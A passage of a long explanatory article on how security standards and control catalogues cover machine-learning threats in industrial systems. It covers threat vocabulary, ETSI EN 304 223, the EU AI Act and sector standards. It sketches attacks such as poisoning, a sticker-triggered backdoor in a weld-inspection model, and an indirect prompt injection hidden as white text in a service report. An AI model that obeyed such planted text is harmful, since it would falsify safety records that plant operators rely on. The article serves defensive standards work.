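# Security standards for machine learning in industry: how control catalogues map machine-learning threats onto software security requirements

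## What a control catalogue is, and what machine learning adds to the threats

A control catalogue is a security standard that lists numbered requirements or controls for one class of systems, such as mobile networks, factory equipment or government computers. Manufacturers build to it, buyers write it into contracts, and test laboratories check products against each item. Standards bodies wrote most of their catalogues for ordinary software, but industry now puts machine-learning models into the same systems to manage radio cells, detect faults in pumps and filter network traffic. Anyone who applies a catalogue to such a system has to work out which existing items still protect the model and which threats the catalogue does not cover.

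### The vocabulary, from one unsigned update

A radio unit on a mobile-phone mast might download software updates from a server and install any file in the right format, without checking who made it.

The asset is whatever the owner wants to protect, which here is the unit's software and the phone service that depends on it for everyone in range. The vulnerability is the weakness, here the missing check. The threat is what could happen because of it, which is that somebody who can reach the server or the network path could replace the vendor's file with an altered one. If somebody does this, it is an attack. Risk combines the harm an event would do with its likelihood, so the same missing check is a high risk on a mast that serves a hospital and a low risk in a locked laboratory. These definitions follow the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), version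 05.00 of the threat analysis for Open RAN, a type of mobile radio network that operators assemble from different vendors' parts over open interfaces. The Alliance took most of them from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An owner who decides to act writes a requirement, which states what the system must achieve, such as "the unit shall install only unaltered software from the vendor." The control is the measure that achieves it. In this example, the vendor computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. Before installing anything, the unit recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. "Secure Update" is one of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 17 security principles.

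To test the control, a tester changes one byte of a genuine update, offers it to the unit and checks that the unit rejects it and logs the attempt. A careful tester also offers last year's genuine version, which still has a valid signature but contains the vulnerabilities the vendor has since fixed. If the unit accepts it, the control meets the requirement as written but leaves a threat open. To catch such cases, engineers record the links from threat to requirement to control to test, a practice called traceability. Coverage is the share of threats on a stated list that at least one control in the catalogue acts on.

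Security engineers usually name three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read something, integrity that nobody changes it without authority, and availability that it works when its users need it. For a finer sorting of threats many analysts use STRIDE, a scheme from Microsoft whose name is made up of the initials of six categories. Applied to the radio unit:

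- Spoofing: an attacker's server passes itself off as the vendor's.
- Tampering: the attacker alters the update on its way to the mast.
- Repudiation: a technician installs a bad version and later denies it, because the unit keeps no log.
- Information disclosure: an outsider copies the update and finds a password inside.
- Denial of service: an attacker floods the update server, and the units go unpatched.
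- Elevation of privilege: someone with a minor maintenance account installs a file that runs with full rights.

In the STRIDE threat model, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service correspond to integrity, confidentiality and availability. The other three categories are spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege, which concern who somebody is, what they did and what they are allowed to do. Integrity, confidentiality and availability cover these concerns poorly.

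### The machine-learning pipeline and who can touch it

A machine-learning model goes through more steps than an ordinary program before it becomes part of a product, and more people handle it. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, version 2.1.1, December 2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, names the main groups. Developers create or adapt the model. System operators install and maintain it. Data custodians control permissions for the data and are responsible for its integrity, and end-users work with the result. One company can hold several of these roles. To see what each group can access, suppose a water plant wants a model that monitors its sensors and raises an alarm when the readings look like a fault or an intrusion.

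The first stage is data collection, in which sensors write pressure, flow and vibration readings into a database. The maintenance crew, the sensor supplier and anyone who has gained access to the plant network can change the readings that reach it. Far more people can contribute data to models that learn from public sources. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that publishers of some large datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and put other content there.

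Plant engineers, a contractor or another program may label the data by marking each stretch of readings as "normal" or "fault". Access to the data can be separate from access to the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus signatures determine its label.

In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which often number in the millions or more. If f is the model's program code, θ its parameters, x a set of readings and y the label for those readings, then the model's output is f(x, θ), and a loss function L measures how far that output is from the label. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the average of L(f(x, θ), y) over all the training records. The developer's engineers can influence this step, as can the cloud company that rents out the machines, the people who write the open-source libraries and the supplier of any pre-trained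 model used as a starting point. In federated learning, many sites train jointly and send updates to a central server, so every site can influence θ.

The trained model is stored as a file of parameters. Anyone with write access to the store can replace the file, and anyone with read access can copy it. To deploy the model, the system operator or an integrator copies it to a machine in the plant, connects it to live sensors and sets the alarm threshold. The people with access at this stage are the same as for the radio unit: administrators, suppliers and anyone on the update path.

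Inference is the everyday use of the finished model to compute an answer for each new input. Access is widest at this step because anyone who can influence a reading can alter the input without an account on the computer that runs the model, and anyone who sees the alarms or receives the scores can study the output.

The last stage is feedback and retraining. Pumps wear and demand shifts, so the operator retrains the model on recent readings, perhaps with the control room's corrections as new labels. Anyone who can influence an input during inference can then also influence the next round of training.

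### The attack families, placed on the pipeline

Poisoning means altering training data, labels, feedback or parameters so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The water plant's retraining gives an attacker an opportunity to do this. Vassilev and colleagues describe how operators often retrain intrusion detectors for industrial control systems as the plant's behaviour drifts, and how an attacker can use that period to feed in signals that imitate corrupted sensors. The detector learns these signals as normal, so the real attack later raises no alarm. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning is difficult because it requires some control over training. The cases they document outside research are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. The operators of all three kept updating their models with material that outsiders supplied,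 so retraining, the last step of the pipeline, deserves more suspicion than most diagrams suggest.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Suppose a contractor training a camera model to inspect welds adds some pictures of bad welds marked with a small yellow sticker and labels them "good". The trained model still rejects bad welds without a sticker, and it passes acceptance tests because none of the test pictures contain one. Later, anyone can get a bad weld accepted by putting a yellow sticker on it. This attack needs access both during training and at inference.

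An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. The attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ, θ) gives a wrong answer while a person would notice little or nothing. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate δ from the slope of the loss function. An attacker without it can find δ by querying the model repeatedly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages on which a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by calculation.

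In the remaining attacks on finished models, the attacker seeks information. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's function or parameters. For example, if a compressor maker sells fault prediction as an online service, a competitor could send it thousands of readings, record the answers and train its own model on them. The copy will not be exact, but it can perform about as well. The attacker can also study the copy freely, which makes evasion of the original easier.

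Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. Training lowers the loss L on the records it uses, so a simple attack computes L for the record and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training records. If the compressor maker trained its model on data from its customers' machines, a rival with some readings from one factory could find out whether that factory is a customer.

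Model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's outputs or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues note that the classic form yields a typical member of a class, not an actual record. This may be harmless for a model that sorts pump noises, but in a face recognition system at a factory gate, each class is one employee, so a typical member of the class is a likeness of that person.

Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models take instructions and data in the same stream of text. Suppose a plant uses a language model to read service reports and update maintenance records. A subcontractor could add white type to a report instructing the model to mark every overdue inspection as complete, and the model may follow it. Specialists call this indirect injection because the attacker never uses the model directly; in direct injection, the attacker is the user. Vassilev and colleagues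 compare the flaw with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models offer no equally firm separation.

The table adds what the attacker must control, the security property under threat and the identifiers Vassilev and colleagues assign. They use "privacy" where ordinary security engineers would often write "confidentiality".

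| Attack family | Step of the pipeline | What the attacker must control | Property damaged | Identifier (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Collection, labelling, training, storage, retraining | Training data, labels, training code or parameters | Availability or integrity | .012, .013, .024 (data); .011, .026, .051 (model) |
| Backdoor | Training, then inference | Training data and later inputs | Integrity | .021, .023 |
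| Evasion | Inference | Inputs | Integrity | .022, .025 |
| Model extraction | Inference | Queries | Privacy | .031 |
| Membership inference | Inference | Queries | Privacy | .033 |
| Model inversion | Inference | Queries, or a copy of the parameters | Privacy | .032 (as "reconstruction") |
| Prompt injection | Inference | Queries (direct) or a document the model reads (indirect) | Any of the three | .018 (direct), .015 (indirect) |

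### Why a valid signature no longer settles the matter

In ordinary software, a programmer specifies the behaviour in code, so if the radio unit does something wrong, there is a line to find, correct and ship in a signed patch. A trained model's behaviour depends on the parameters θ, which are learned from the training data, so a reviewer who reads every line of f learns almost nothing about what the model will answer.

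A correct, signed and fully patched program can still give the answer an attacker wants, through either poisoning or evasion. If the model was poisoned before the vendor signed the file, the signature confirms only that the customer has received the poisoned model. In evasion, the file is what the vendor intended, and the attack comes through the input that the system is built to accept. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they pass on (provision 5.2.4-1.2), which protects against a swap in storage or transit but not against either of these attacks. The same standard warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

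Researchers have built detectors that inspect a model's parameters for backdoors, mostly for image models with a fixed trigger. But Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Repair is uncertain too, since some backdoors survive further training by the customer. Defences in general lack firm guarantees. Cryptographers can prove that some schemes are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt a defence because it has worked so far. A catalogue's requirement for a verified signature is therefore easier to check than a requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI also imposes in substance (provision 5.1.2-2). The signature is either verified or not, while resistance to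 attack is a matter of degree and can be measured only against the attacks that someone thought to try.

STRIDE also accommodates some machine-learning threats better than others. Poisoning fits under tampering, and extraction under information disclosure. Evasion fits badly because the attacker has altered nothing in storage, has stolen no identity and may have used only the access that every customer has. An analyst can classify it as tampering with an input, but an integrity check, the usual remedy for tampering, won't detect a sticker that was already on the weld when the camera photographed it.

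The older controls are still needed, because models run on computers and an attacker who can log in as administrator doesn't need a gradient-based attack. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to the ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, but note that studies of real vulnerabilities support protecting the whole system, including its software, networks and storage.

### The public threat lists

Authors of standards seldom compile the machine-learning threats from nothing. They draw on a handful of public lists, which differ in kind.

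The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, draws on the research literature to classify attacks by type of system, stage of learning, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It also discusses defences and their limits. It is voluntary guidance and contains no requirements. NIST's page for the report, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists the March 2025 edition, E2025. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the first page of the index of attack identifiers, so anyone who copies identifiers into a threat analysis should check that notice first.

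MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a knowledge base of what attackers do. It lists tactics (the attacker's aim at a given moment, such as getting a first foothold), techniques for achieving each aim, mitigations and case studies. A "maturity" label grades the evidence for each technique; "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The list grows quickly. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 of autumn 2025 had 66 techniques, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, counts 84 in version 5.1.0 of November. After a further update in April 2026, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the team had moved to monthly releases. A reference to ATLAS therefore needs a version number to identify which list is meant.

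OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes short lists for practitioners. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10 (2023) includes an "output integrity attack", in which an attacker alters the model's output after the model has produced it. This is ordinary tampering with data in transit, so the list mixes general software threats with threats specific to machine learning, which NIST tries to keep separate. OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for language-model applications and a broader guide, the AI Exchange. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* in December 2021. It is the closest of the four to a control catalogue because it links threats to vulnerabilities and vulnerabilities to controls, but it predates the wide use of language models.

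Standards bodies cite all four publishers, but seldom the same documents. The O-RAN ALLIANCE cites the 2023 OWASP Top 10 and ENISA's 2021 report for its machine-learning threats. ETSI cites the OWASP AI Exchange, a 2023 ENISA report, and ATLAS, without giving a version. It also cites the earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, E2023, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), although the newer edition had been out for about nine months. The two bodies share none of these lists, so an engineer who must satisfy both has to match their threats by hand.

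## Choosing a catalogue: which standard applies and how it is built

The supplier of the water plant's monitoring model has a limited choice of catalogue because it must first meet the requirements set by law and by its customer. If it sells in the European Union, one or more laws apply to the product, and these laws differ in how much they require for the model. The plant's owner may already buy controllers and software under IEC 62443, the standard series for industrial automation, and will probably require it in this contract too. If these requirements leave the model itself unprotected, the supplier needs a further catalogue, whose strengths and gaps will depend largely on how it was written.

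### Three designs

An overlay is a selection of controls from a general catalogue that organisations already use, reworded for one kind of system. If the general catalogue has a control for verifying software before it runs, the overlay can define a model's parameter file as software for this purpose. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays on SP 800-53, its federal control catalogue, with separate ones for uses such as predictive models and AI agents. An organisation that already works with the general catalogue can adopt an overlay with little extra work, because it keeps its assessors, its forms and much of its evidence from earlier audits. Overlays can include new controls, but because drafting starts from existing controls rather than from threats, it is easy to overlook a threat that resembles nothing in the general catalogue, such as the yellow sticker on the weld.

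A stand-alone AI baseline is a new catalogue for AI systems in every sector. A company that has never used a catalogue can start with it, and a hospital and a pump maker can use the same text. It can also define duties for the people who handle data and models, whose roles older catalogues seldom name. But because it isn't written for a particular product, it can't specify which interface to encrypt or how many wrong answers are too many.

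To build a sector catalogue, experts list the assets of one architecture, work out what could go wrong with each, and write requirements to address those threats. The O-RAN ALLIANCE does this for Open RAN. Traceability is strongest in this kind of catalogue, because an engineer who doubts a requirement can look up the threat behind it. The requirements can also be specific. For each Open RAN interface, the O-RAN ALLIANCE states which protocol provides encryption and which provides authentication. However, a sector catalogue is of little use outside its sector, and a group of experts has to keep it current. The Alliance's threat analysis, cited above in version 05.00, had reached version 8.0 by February 2026.

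### ETSI EN 304 223, a stand-alone baseline

The text of ETSI's standard began in Britain and, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, builds on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI cyber security and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a leftover from the British original. ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, put it to the national standards bodies from 8 September to 8 December, and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

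The standard applies to AI models and systems that will be deployed, including deep neural networks and generative AI. It excludes academics who build systems only for research. It defines an AI system broadly, as an engineered system that produces forecasts, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs for human-defined objectives, so it still covers a pump maker that uses a simpler model than a neural network. All 25 documents in the reference list are informative, so a company can conform to the standard without applying any of them.

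ETSI groups its provisions under 13 principles and the principles under five life-cycle phases. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks what a company must do to conform and "should" marks a recommendation. There are 72 numbered provisions, the same total that ETSI (2025) gave for the predecessor. Of these, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should" and four use both. In the table, "operators" are system operators and "custodians" are data custodians.

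| Phase | Principle, shortened | Primarily applies to | Shall | Should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Operators, developers, custodians | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Operators, developers | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats, manage risks | Developers, operators | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 | 0 |
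| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 | 0 |
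| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users | No role stated | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 11. Deliver updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. That suits a product that does not change after release, but poisoning often happens later, through retraining, and most of the provisions on monitoring a running model are recommendations. System operators must log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1), but analysing those logs for drift or signs of poisoning is only recommended (5.4.2-2). The provisions on attacks that seek information are also a mix of requirements and recommendations. A developer who offers outside customers an API, the interface through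 which other programs query the model, must apply controls against attacks made through it. ETSI gives rate limiting as an example. Checking whether the model's outputs let somebody reconstruct the training data and hiring independent testers are both only recommended.

The assignment of duties to roles is the feature a buyer is most likely to find missing from older catalogues. At the water plant, the supplier is the developer and the plant is the system operator. If the plant's own engineers adapt the model, the plant is both. The plant must tell its control-room staff before it updates the model. If the supplier finds a threat it can't resolve, it must inform the plant, and the plant must inform the end-users (5.1.3-2). End-users have one binding duty, which is to protect sensitive data, such as training data, against unauthorised access.

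The "primarily applies to" line does not always name every group that has duties under a principle. Principle 2 lists only operators and developers, yet provision 5.1.2-5 requires data custodians to make sure that the system's intended use fits the sensitivity of its training data. The standard also has a fifth group, "affected entities", which, despite the name, it defines as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect.

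### Two provisions in detail

Under the first sentence of provision 5.1.3-1, on threat modelling, developers and system operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". This requirement is binding and covers the whole system, including the servers and networks around the model. The second sentence uses "should", so it only recommends that threat modelling include regular reviews and address AI-specific attacks. Its examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, but not evasion or prompt injection. Read literally, the provision lets a supplier meet the binding requirement with an analysis that covers stolen passwords and unpatched servers but omits poisoning. An assessor who objected would have to rely on another provision, such as the duty to withstand adversarial attacks in 5.1.2-2.

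The three sub-provisions that follow all use "shall". Threat modelling must cover risks that arise when somebody adds or changes a setting. Developers must manage the risk from unneeded functions, for instance when a product uses a model that accepts text and images but only sends it text. System operators must apply controls to the risks they have identified, though ETSI lets them consider "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Two water plants with the same model and the same threat analysis could therefore choose different controls and both conform.

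Provision 5.2.1-4.1, on data integrity, requires developers, data custodians and system operators to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" when designing the model. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. How much each party has to do depends on its access to the data and on where the data are stored. The provision also requires the parties to repeat the checks when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This is the most valuable requirement in the provision for the water plant, because the plant retrains its model regularly.

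The provision specifies no method, error rate or test. A filter that discards negative pressure readings arguably satisfies the wording but would not stop an attacker who feeds in plausible values. The provision ends by referring to clause 5.2.2 for open-source material, but that clause covers infrastructure and contains nothing on open source. Anyone who records traceability links from the standard should check such cross-references by hand.

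### The guide and the conformance document

ETSI addresses the complaint about vagueness in a companion document, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025), which has a clause of examples for each of the 72 provisions. The guide runs to 74 pages, compared with 16 for the standard. ETSI wrote it for the April 2025 specification, but the provision numbers are the same in the standard. Because the guide is a technical report, it contains recommendations, not "shall" requirements. A company that follows one of its examples has a good argument that it conforms, but an assessor may disagree.

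Industrial users will have to adapt the guide's examples to their own systems. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article about the standard, lists five of the guide's use cases: a company's customer chatbot, a hospital chatbot, a law firm's research assistant, a fraud detector, and a model that generates text, audio and images. Only the fraud detector resembles the models in pumps and radio networks.

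A second companion, TS 104 216, is meant to specify how assessors evaluate a system against the provisions. The standard already cites it, but techUK reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes how ETSI earlier paired its standard for consumer devices with a specification for conformance assessment, which the German security agency values because it makes test results comparable. Until assessors of AI systems have an equivalent, two laboratories could examine the same filter under 5.2.1-4.1 and reach opposite conclusions.

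ETSI (2026) has also announced a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with stricter specifications "where necessary". Its subjects include deepfakes, disinformation and copyright, so it will matter less to makers of industrial equipment.

### What gives a catalogue force

ETSI's standard isn't binding by itself, and the simplest way to make a catalogue binding is a contract. The water plant can name EN 304 223 in its purchase terms, with the version number, and refuse delivery if the supplier doesn't conform. The AI Standards Hub, a British body that helps organisations use AI standards, promotes the standard as a common baseline that organisations can reference. Under the standard itself, a developer or operator who works with an external provider must carry out due diligence, but only *should* ensure that the provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7).

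Certification adds an outside tester, as in the assurance programme that the O-RAN ALLIANCE is setting up with GSMA, the mobile operators' association. A sector regulator has more power, because it can keep a product off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can refuse a connected medical device whose maker has not submitted the cybersecurity information required by law.

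Legislators can also turn a voluntary baseline into law, as Australia did with EN 303 645, ETSI's standard for consumer devices. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that Australia's mandatory rules based on that standard apply to makers and suppliers of smart devices from 4 March 2026. EN 304 223 could become the basis for law in the same way.

In the European Union, a law usually states the goal, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the detail. A company that follows the resulting harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". As Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains, this means a regulator treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't has to prove by other means that it meets the law. The presumption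 begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that conforms to ETSI's AI standard, EN 304 223, can use the evidence in its argument to a regulator, but it gets no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. ETSI says the standard is positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but the Estonian standards body, which has adopted the text as a national standard, lists "None" under directives or regulations.

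### Article 15 of the AI Act, and the new dates

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Under its fifth paragraph, such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The paragraph then lists, by name, what the technical solutions must address "where appropriate":

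- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these threats. Model extraction, membership inference and model inversion would count as confidentiality attacks. Prompt injection is not listed separately, but a lawyer could classify it under inputs designed to make the model err.

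Whether the water plant's model is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes safety components in the supply of water, and Recital 55 mentions systems that monitor water pressure as a possible example. The same recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A model that warns of dangerous pump faults is therefore probably high-risk, even if it also looks for intruders, but one that looks only for intruders is not.

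These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing these dates in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, the reasoning was that the rules for high-risk systems should start to apply once support tools, including harmonised standards, were available. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

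For AI inside regulated products, the procedure for demonstrating compliance largely follows the older product law. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue that this arrangement produces a risk classification that gives too little weight to AI-specific risks. A machine builder, for example, could complete a procedure that was designed for crushing hazards and electrical faults and barely considers the model.

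Other laws apply alongside the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) counts the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive, among others, as part of the same legal framework. NIS2 puts duties on operators of essential services, including water companies. The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercially available hardware and software, so it applies to the supplier. It takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026).

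Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The supplier can combine the paperwork but must still address poisoning and evasion. The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are only now arriving. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first of them to 18 November 2026.

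### The European draft and ISO/IEC 27090

The standard meant to support Article 15(5) is still a draft, prEN 18282, at the end of 2026. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that work alongside ETSI. According to the public listing of CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the text went out for enquiry, the round of comments by national bodies, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The listing gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and the status as "Not Harmonized". In Germany the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the national edition of the draft.

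If the work stays on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will get the standard less than eleven months before their duties begin. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the final formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Publication also doesn't give a standard harmonised status. A sister standard on quality management for AI providers was further along, and CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records the close of its approval vote on 11 June 2026, but the listing marks it "Not Harmonized". The process has also drawn outside criticism. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request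 to the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work.

The draft's central clause follows Article 15(5) of the Act, with a section for each of the five items listed there. Each section has sub-clauses headed prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control, 25 in all, so an engineer with a threat analysis can see at once which sub-clause a control belongs to. ETSI's standard, by contrast, spreads the provisions that bear on poisoning over at least five principles. Threats to generative AI, which the Act doesn't list, get a single undivided section in the draft. A separate clause covers testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning and how much the tester should assume an attacker knows about the model.

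Two features of the draft limit what a buyer can expect from it. First, it covers only AI-specific security. It states that conventional requirements for the surrounding infrastructure still apply but are out of scope, so the supplier will always need a second catalogue. Second, where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is hard to avoid because few defences come with guarantees, but it means that much of the dispute will be about the provider's justification rather than the standard.

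The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is finished, and its listing gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date. According to its scope, it is meant to inform organisations of any kind that develop or use AI systems about the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them. Because the scope is worded as guidance, a supplier can use the standard to compile its threat list or justify a control, but ETSI's provisions are better for a buyer who wants a checklist.

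### The catalogues by sector

Most industrial buyers begin with the catalogue of their own sector. Carmakers must satisfy UN Regulation No. 155 to get type approval in the countries that apply it, and they commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to do so. Makers of medical software use IEC 81001-5-1, which covers security over the product's life cycle. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The telecoms row below gives the editions of February 2026. The other rows give the editions current in 2025, so a buyer should check for newer ones before signing a contract.

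| Sector | Catalogue | Edition | Names machine-learning threats? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms (Open RAN) | O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications | Version 14.0, February 2026 | Yes | By contract |
| Industrial automation | IEC 62443, parts 3-3 (systems) and 4-2 (components) | 2013 and 2019 | No | By contract or certification |
| Vehicles | UN Regulation No. 155; ISO/SAE 21434 | In force since 2021; 2021 | No | The regulation by law, the standard by contract |
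| Medical devices | IEC 81001-5-1; FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | 2021; January 2025 | The standard no, the draft guidance yes | Neither by itself; US law requires cybersecurity information for connected devices |
| US federal systems | NIST SP 800-53 | Revision 5, release 5.2.0, August 2025 | No; AI overlays in preparation | Yes, for federal agencies |

The catalogues in this table with the most legal force do not cover poisoning or evasion, and the one that covers them most fully depends on contracts to be binding. A carmaker can obtain type approval without mentioning poisoning, and an agency can implement every control in its SP 800-53 baseline and still not know whether its models are vulnerable to either attack. This is partly because committees finished most of the catalogues before machine learning was common in the products they cover, and a document with legal effect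 takes years to change.

In telecoms, the O-RAN ALLIANCE lists 14 mandatory items under "AI/ML Security". Some are requirements, such as model integrity and the prevention of data poisoning. Others are particular techniques, such as adversarial training, differential privacy and model distillation, and not all of them suit every model. Since 2025 ETSI has also published the Alliance's four main security documents, so "the ETSI security standard" in a tender could mean either the general AI baseline or the Open RAN catalogue.

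### Whether one more AI standard was needed

Part of EN 304 223 covers what a company with a certified security management system already does. The standard requires a vulnerability disclosure policy, an incident plan, logs, access control and a secure software supply chain, and a well-run industrial supplier had all of these before it trained its first model. With ISO/IEC 27090 and the coming European standard, the supplier faces three general documents on AI security within about thirteen months.

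ETSI replies that AI has risks that traditional software did not, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and that the standard combines established practice with new measures for those risks. ETSI also rejects the charge that it worked in isolation, saying that experts from CEN and CENELEC's AI committee and from the relevant ISO/IEC groups took part. It has mapped its requirements to the AI Act, NIST's AI cybersecurity profile and Singapore's guidelines so that companies can reuse their work. According to techUK, the UK government will align its Code of Practice with the standard, which would remove one duplicate set of requirements.

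The first half of the reply holds for some provisions but not others. No ordinary software catalogue would require a developer to record where its public training data came from, or to repeat data checks at each retraining. Those provisions justify a new document, though perhaps a shorter one. The mappings help less than ETSI suggests, because they save reading time but don't oblige an assessor for one scheme to accept evidence from another. ETSI published its AI Act mapping in May 2025 (ETSI, 2025), a year before prEN 18282 went out for enquiry, so that edition can't link ETSI's provisions to the clauses that will matter most to providers of high-risk systems.

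ETSI's text and the European draft, prEN 18282, overlap because they are the work of separate bodies with different scopes. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 at the Commission's request, and it covers only AI-specific threats to high-risk systems. ETSI's text covers every deployed system and includes ordinary controls. A supplier who sells the water plant a model today can use ETSI's text and ISO/IEC 27090. If the model is high-risk, the supplier will probably also want the European standard before December 2027. Organizing its evidence by attack from the start would save some work later, because the European draft arranges its clauses by attack.

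## Listing the assets and threats: the Open RAN inventory

The sector catalogue for Open RAN is based on the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat analysis, whose inventory has about 240 rows in version 5.0. The analysis contains no binding requirements, so the Alliance now classifies it as a technical report, but the Alliance's security group uses it to decide which requirements to write. An engineer who wants to know whether anyone has considered a particular attack on a model has to start with this document.

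### Where the models sit

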